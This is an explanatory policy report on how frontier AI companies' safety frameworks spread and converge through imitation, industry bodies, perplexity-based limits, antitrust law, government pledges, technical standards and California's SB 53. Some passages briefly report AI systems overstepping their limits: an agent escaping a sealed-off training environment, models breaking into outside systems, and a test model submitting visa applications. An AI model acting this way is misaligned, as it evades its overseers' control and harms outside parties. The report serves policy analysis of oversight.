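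Amodei doesn't name a practice, a rival or a date, so outsiders can't check his claim. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that it could mislead people. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices were why they chose the company. Rivals could then overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

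Recruits can also reward companies only for what they can see. A researcher with two job offers can easily find out whether each company has a framework, but not whether its testers gave a model 10 million tokens or 100 million. If recruits drive imitation, companies should copy the parts of each other's frameworks faster than they match the strictness of each other's tests. METR's and SaferAI's comparisons found roughly that pattern, though other explanations fit it too.

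Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a company does the most to improve other companies' practices when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". The strategy is worthwhile only if the improvement in practices outweighs the danger from the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

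### Which practices have spread

Dated cases are better evidence than Amodei's general account. The last row of the table shows a looser practice.

| Practice | Who went first | Who followed | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Timing, though METR was promoting the idea to everyone |
| Paired reports on capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI credits Anthropic in a footnote |
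| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, later that autumn | OpenAI's chief executive promised the same kind of access |
| Publishing pretraining scores | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Anthropic, 4 December 2026 | Anthropic describes its disclosure as a response |
| Making commitments depend on rivals | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Timing only |

The paired reports are the clearest case in which one company's practice changed the text of another's framework. Support for embedded evaluators has spread faster than the access they are meant to have. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards in his response to Amodei's first essay. However, OpenAI has so far given its evaluators less access than an employee has.

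This time Anthropic followed OpenAI, and the exchange of pretraining scores took only twelve days. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz quoted him on 30 November in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's, "responding in kind", as he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This fits Amodei's theory well, with the pressure coming from commentators instead of recruits, though publishing a curve is a much smaller commitment than delaying a model.

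Both companies may have adopted the looser practice in response to the same competition, rather than one copying the other. Anthropic's earlier policies had already left room for it, so the company hardly needed OpenAI's example. In that case, competition would still make convergence on high standards harder even if companies stopped reading one another's documents.

Altman has since said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Yet OpenAI's framework still contains its competitor clause.

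Employees, whose preferences are supposed to drive the race to the top, have also described its limits. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) mentions a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. They would have had less reason to ask if they thought they could achieve this by choosing between employers.

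### What the Frontier Model Forum does

By mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members, its four founders plus Amazon and Meta, and all six had frameworks. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Forum members averaged 8.8 of the nine elements, while the six companies outside the Forum averaged 6.0. Members also had a higher average SaferAI score, 24% against 14%.

This doesn't show that the Forum improved anyone's framework. Its members include the companies that wrote the earliest frameworks, and most members have far more money and staff than non-members such as Cohere or Magic. Members' SaferAI scores also ranged from 18% to 34%, so membership had not made their commitments equally strong.

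The Frontier Model Forum mostly describes what its members already do. It presents its 2025 report on thresholds as "a survey of common risk taxonomies and thresholds". Where members disagree about whether to compare a new model with a fixed date or with rival models, the Forum sets out the drawbacks of each approach without choosing one, and suggests that the question "may benefit from harmonized practices".

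In that report, the Forum counted advanced cyberattacks among the dangers that companies increasingly agreed a framework should cover. Eight months later Anthropic, a founding member, dropped its cyber category. Any pressure the Forum's description put on Anthropic to keep the category wasn't enough.

A description can still influence companies that are writing their first framework, because it gives them a list of parts to include. The Forum is also working on standardised methods for assessing capabilities, which would do more for convergence than another survey. Companies that used the same test with the same budget would agree on how to get a result, though they could still disagree about the result itself. The Forum says that deciding how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits needs public discussion and a wide range of views. That is a sensible position for an industry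 association, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk, the most important number in any common standard, undecided.

The Forum also mentions channels for developers to voluntarily disclose problems to one another. A company that discovers a new way around its filters could warn the others, and all of them could block it without changing their frameworks. Such warnings may be the most useful thing members share. But outsiders can't see these exchanges, and a voluntary channel works least well when a disclosure would embarrass the company or help a competitor.

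### What METR passes between companies

The evidence that METR shaped the frameworks is stronger than the evidence that the Forum did. The Forum's own history lists METR's 2023 primer alongside the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the main parts of METR's template appear in frameworks across the industry.

But METR couldn't make companies keep the parts they came to dislike. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened the promise to pause, for example. The structure, which demands little of a company, survived best.

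METR now works inside companies, so it could pass good methods from one to another. But it can't share most of what it learns, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. The evidence that would best show rivals the possible dangers of their own acceleration also contains information about how to accelerate.

Research methods spread more easily. Apollo Research staff wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Apollo published it on 3 December. They propose a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common in a model. The paper doesn't set a standard, but companies need common measurements before they can have common thresholds for such traits.

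### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that it and its rivals compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to help set common limits on development. This proposal was more ambitious than sharing methods.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. To test it, researchers take text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

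loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that predicts better has a lower loss and perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

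Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure is attractive because it has kept working while models have maxed out many benchmarks. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a given limit until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better tools to watch it, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He doesn't say where the first limit should be.

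### Why the scores are hard to compare

Each company measures loss on its own private code. This keeps the test out of the training data, but one company's code may be more predictable than another's. Kaplan therefore thinks only the slopes of the companies' loss curves can be compared, according to the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A slope shows how fast a company is improving, but setting a common limit also requires knowing each company's current level.

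Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. One company's system splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800:

900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90

900 ÷ 800 ≈ 1.13

These scores differ by about as much as OpenAI's entire improvement from 0.99 to 0.76, yet the models are equally good. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for this.

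Companies could avoid the tokenizer problem by calculating loss per character. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because a public text might end up in the training data and no company wants to hand its private code to a rival. An outside evaluator could keep a secret text and score every company's model on it, but companies would have to let the evaluator test models still in development.

Even perfectly comparable scores would not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan makes this point by comparing OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

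| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against pretraining scores below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly through training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

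Kaplan's larger worry is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes him as calling possibly "a more dangerous path". oaoage also reports his objection that a company can shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Lorica points out that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, so their models might improve suddenly once the limit was lifted.

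How much would a limit slow progress, then? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at models with downloadable weights and compared those whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a year's worth of progress would take almost two years:

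1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9

The interval runs from 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov treats the halving as the most a limit could achieve, because companies would redirect their efforts, and he isn't sure the result carries over. Still, a limit with even half that effect would give safety researchers valuable time.

Most of these objections are to using perplexity as the only measure. Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many possible schemes and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Perplexity seems most useful as a warning that a much stronger base model is coming, and least useful as the sole condition for letting a company continue.

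### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own case for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they said that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit.

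Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki adds measurements that could support such rules.

| | OpenAI's proposals | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How capable models become | How fast AI improves AI, and the overall pace |
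| How to measure it | Perplexity and other measurements | Several measures, including overall capability, ability to evade monitoring and AI's effect on research |
| First limit | Not specified | A waiting period: 60 to 90 days in law, 14 days at Anthropic for now |
| Who checks | Companies check one another's safety claims | Auditors and embedded evaluators |
| What makes it binding | Each developer's promise | Legislation |

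The two companies agree on more than the table shows. Both want developers to hold back until oversight improves, and both argue that no company can do this alone for long. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a sealed-off training environment.

Enforcement is the weakest part of OpenAI's plan. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check whether companies follow the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. Each company would in effect grade its own tests of its own code, with some freedom over how to calculate the score. Checks by rivals would be better than nothing, since rivals have the expertise and a motive to find fault, but they are also the people a company least wants to show its unreleased models to.

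Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a better approach to checking. It proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power, and that outside evaluators monitor such figures. These measures may also be better indicators of runaway self-improvement than a model's score at predicting text. But companies would have to agree on definitions, and "research performed by AI" is no easier to define than a capability threshold.

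Besides delaying the training of its next model, Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on improving later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines that self-improvement takes six generations of models once it gets going. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the total would be 84 days:

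6 × 14 = 84

The legal version would add 360 to 540 days. Either delay would probably be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic fairly calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step. It could show whether a company can keep its newest model out of its own research, and rivals could copy it if it works.

No company had added any of this to its framework by early December. OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework will be the first chance to see whether a proposal for shared limits becomes a commitment.

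### Competition law

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that they did so mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

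The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to hold back together. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object when companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case therefore depends on the difference between agreement and imitation.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. If a court decided that endorsing a rival's proposal could amount to an agreement, executives would have reason to stop praising one another's safety ideas. That would weaken both the race to the top and any formal pact.

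Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could "individually" use, which leaves each company to decide whether to adopt the common limits. He may or may not have chosen this wording for legal reasons. But a common limit does little good unless companies expect one another to keep it, and checking one another's claims takes regular contact. That expectation and contact would also make the shared limits look more like an agreement.

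Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and presented the antitrust waiver he wanted as narrow. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration saw this as an attempt to protect their position. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but also suggests how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime.

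The suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown that bound only the leading companies would do little to protect them from competition, because smaller companies could use the time to catch up. It would protect the leaders if the rules also held back smaller companies, or if it let the leaders save money by competing less hard with one another. An exemption limited to safety information would raise fewer of these concerns. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed one for threat information in July.

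Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes several existing legal routes and argues that they leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether an agreement to slow new capabilities needs special protection. One answer it offered the panel was that existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Guidance may also become clearer, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

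Common test methods and warnings about new attacks should be the easiest for such guidance to allow because, unlike a shared limit on capability, they don't restrict what a company can build or sell. Companies could therefore get clear permission to measure danger in the same way long before they get permission to agree on a capability limit.

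## Technical standards and pledges made to governments

Companies that struggle to agree on limits with one another can still make the same promise to a government or follow the same technical standard, though neither is legally binding. AI developers have made several pledges to governments, including voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. The two most relevant to safety frameworks are the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House accord of 2026. Enough time has passed since the Seoul commitments to check whether the companies kept them.

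### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. It could base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or plans for releasing the model. If the company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

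The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for meeting these commitments and to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no one was assigned to judge whether it had met its commitments.

### Who kept the promise

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's list. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only its summary of existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, which has little to do with the severe risks the pledge was about.

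The list has changed little since. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai) in its summer 2026 index. Inflection has a better excuse than most, because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. Mistral and Zhipu kept building capable models and releasing their weights, so the pledge plainly applied to them.

METR's counts of what the twelve frameworks contain also show how far the frameworks meet the pledge. The table compares those counts with the total of twenty signatories.

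| Part of the pledge | Nearest element in METR's comparison | Signatories with it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility internally | Accountability | 12 |
| Protect model weights | Security of model weights | 11 |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Don't deploy if the risk stays too high | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Don't develop if the risk stays too high | Conditions for halting development | 8 |

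The match is imperfect because the pledge allowed thresholds not based on capabilities. Even so, fewer than half of the signatories wrote down a threshold and a promise to stop, the two things that would most constrain them.

The pledge could have prompted at most nine companies to publish frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. The timing suggests that it did prompt several of the nine. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the deadline, though xAI's document was only a draft. Six such different companies would probably not have finished in the same month without the pledge.

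The pledge did much less to stop companies from weakening their promises afterwards. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. Yet OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, and Anthropic's requires a delay only in situations that depend on rivals. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold. The companies could correctly reply that they set the thresholds and are free to move them, but this means the promise does little to constrain them.

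### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a run of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The text runs to fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and asks each company for four layers of controls:

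1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

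Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open whether the four steps will later become law.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord brought in nobody new. Its demands are different, though.

| | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
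|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies from six countries | 6 American companies |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| When to stop | When safeguards can't keep risk below a threshold | Not specified |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Role of the board | Not specified | Independent committee |
| Publication | A framework, with some details withheld | Not required |

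The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on auditing and the board's role. An auditor checking whether controls work might have caught the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters sooner. The change could be larger at SpaceXAI. The company had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, but Elon Musk later signed the accord, which requires an external evaluator.

The auditor checks whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. Suppose one company designs a filter to stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and another designs one to stop 60. If both filters perform as designed, both companies can pass. The accord could therefore lead companies to follow their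 own documents more closely without making those documents more similar.

The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as the head of an auditing firm points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but Desai is right that the accord omits them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

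The terms may be light partly because of who wrote them. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observed that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

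Trump called the accord "morally binding". Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei described it as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were already accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### What has happened since

The accord came without dates or penalties, but related federal work now has a deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and created a working group on the accord. The task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

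The task force is also building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems early. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. It is therefore unclear what they would do if a company reported a problem late.

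*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable that the task force and the six companies settled on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

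The Seoul deadlines worked, at least for getting companies to produce documents, so most of the companies will probably meet these too. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its minimum standards internally, so the six companies could end up with six different sets.

Anthropic and OpenAI may argue that their embedded evaluators already satisfy the third layer, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". That would be a generous reading, because METR has been measuring how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which is different from checking whether the company's filters and monitors work.

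### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants a broader agreement, this time between governments. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records. His proposed Manchester Compact would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safeguards before introducing its own AI law.

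The G20 is a sensible choice of forum. Eighteen of the twenty Seoul signatories have their headquarters in member countries, including the three Chinese ones, which the White House accord leaves out. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, the plan needs both the United States and China. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later Trump told reporters that he saw little reason to cooperate further, because America was ahead. Incident reporting therefore looks like the part of the plan most likely to be agreed, and common thresholds look much less likely.

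Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have already signed a smaller British pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting hosted by King Charles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British–American relations, drafted the principles. Principles for "responsible development" are easier to agree to than a threshold, and Microsoft's signature does little to explain why it stayed out of the accord.

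### How a technical standard gains force

A pledge records what a company intends, while a technical standard describes a product or process in enough detail for someone else to check it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies send experts, who turn a proposal into a series of drafts, and the countries then vote. For a draft to pass, at least two-thirds of participating members must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The process commonly takes up to three years, and ISO and IEC normally review each standard every five years.

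A voluntary standard can become a requirement when lawmakers refer to it in legislation, as the European Union does, or when a large customer demands it. For example, American agencies buy cloud services from companies that meet security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory with no power to compel anyone.

Insurers have similar leverage, because they can charge uncertified companies more or refuse to cover them. AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, has its own standard, AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC has joined with the American accountants' association to combine certification with an established security audit, and that it retests agents every quarter. Quarterly retesting is very fast for a standard, but AIUC-1 covers failures that a business customer might suffer, which insurers can price because they happen often. Insurers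 have less leverage over severe risks, because no insurer could pay for the damage that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, which may run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What exists for severe risks

Most existing standards cover the general management of AI.

| Document | Status | Bearing on severe risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published December 2023 | General only |
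| ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk management | Published February 2023 | General only |
| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for bodies that certify AI management systems | Published July 2025 | General only |
| European standards from CEN and CENELEC | Requested in 2023; first draft out for public comment in October 2025 | Mostly uses such as hiring and credit |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published January 2023 | General only |
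| NIST Generative AI Profile | Published July 2024 | Lists weapons information among twelve risks |
| NIST AI 800-1, managing misuse of powerful models | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | Direct |
| NIST AI 800-2, automated benchmark tests | Draft in January 2026 | Indirect, through test methods |

Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. The standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities or require any response to them, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its cyber category a year later.

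ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems, is relevant to the gap Desai describes. The White House could borrow its rules on competence and impartiality, but those rules do not cover how to judge whether a filter against bioweapons is strong enough.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act. They could not simply adopt the international standards, because those let an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The work was due in April 2025 but ran late, and in October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures to catch up. Most of the standards concern AI in sensitive uses. The Act deals with the most powerful general models separately.

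NIST's drafts on misuse come closest to a public standard for safety frameworks. They recommend that a developer anticipate how people could misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the weights against theft, test for misuse and confirm before release that the safeguards are sufficient. The companies' own frameworks have a similar structure and the same central gap, since the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

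The drafts came from the part of NIST that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center also tests models, so unlike most standards committees, it can find out whether a test works before recommending it.

### Speed, influence and bad tests

Pledges take far less time to produce than standards. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signature in about a week, and the Seoul companies had nine months to write their frameworks. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in 34 months, less time than ISO often needs for one standard. Ziosi and colleagues identified the slowness of standard-setting as one reason existing standards fit frontier AI badly.

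The international standards process is slower than the accord but has a better claim to legitimacy. Draft standards go out for comment, countries vote on them, and a committee has to answer objections. Only a small group of executives and officials had a say in the accord. Companies can still influence standards committees, though less visibly. Committee work is unpaid and can last years. Large developers can assign staff to it, but universities and consumer groups usually can't, so the committee members who best understand frontier models will often work for the companies that have to follow the standard.

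A standard can also keep a poor test in use. Suppose a committee had set a threshold of 13 steps on AISI's simulated network attack but allowed only 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have stayed below the threshold, although it passes it with more tokens. Until the next review, a company could cite an international standard as proof that such a model needed no extra safeguards. Tests also become outdated quickly, as Anthropic's tests of automated research did.

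Standards for reporting tests would stay useful longer than standards that set pass marks. A committee could require every company to publish its token budget, the number of attempts, which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were switched off. Those details will matter whichever test is used, and they would let outsiders judge whether two companies' conclusions were comparable. NIST's draft on benchmark tests is a step towards such reporting standards, though benchmarks are the easiest kind of test to standardise and the least informative about uplift.

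The six signatories of the accord could agree on a reporting format at one of their regular meetings, years before an international committee could. A shared format should also carry less antitrust risk than a shared limit. However, Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States would have no part in writing it, and the six companies may leave out whatever they would all prefer not to publish.

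## Laws that require or build on safety frameworks

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws or official codes that call on large AI developers to have a safety framework. These rules push the frameworks to cover the same topics, but do much less to make the commitments equally strong, because in most places each company still sets its own standards.

Lawmakers mostly followed the industry. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared nine legal and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that they share an approach to governing powerful models (publish a framework, assess the risks, reduce them) but differ in which models and harms they cover. State bills that went well beyond existing practice failed, while milder ones that matched it passed. CSIS says the schemes are similar partly because many of the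 same companies, academics and campaign groups gave advice on both sides of the Atlantic.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

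The table compares those topics with the nine elements that METR looked for in twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, just before the law took effect.

| Element | Companies that had it (of 12) | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| Updating the policy | 12 | Yes |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Yes, for unreleased weights |
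| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No, only a review before deployment |
| When or how often to evaluate | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | 7 | No |

California therefore required what most companies already had and left out the elements that would constrain them most. It also added some topics that METR's list lacks: the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents, the risks of using a model internally, and how the company incorporates national and international standards. A company could meet the requirement on standards even if it follows very few, as long as it explains this.

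SB 53 standardises the harms that a framework has to cover. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

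SB 53 sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while SB 53 requires every developer it covers to address attacks that a model carries out by itself. If a criminal directs the model, the law covers the model's help only with weapons. But SB 53 does not specify how capable a model must be, or how likely the harm must be, before the company has to act.

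The computing threshold may exclude some of the most capable models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10²⁶ operations by May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These estimates could be wrong, since developers know their own figures better than outsiders do, and Anthropic has written separate documents for its legal duties, which suggests it expects such laws to apply to it. But if the estimates are roughly right, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold in California's law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition.

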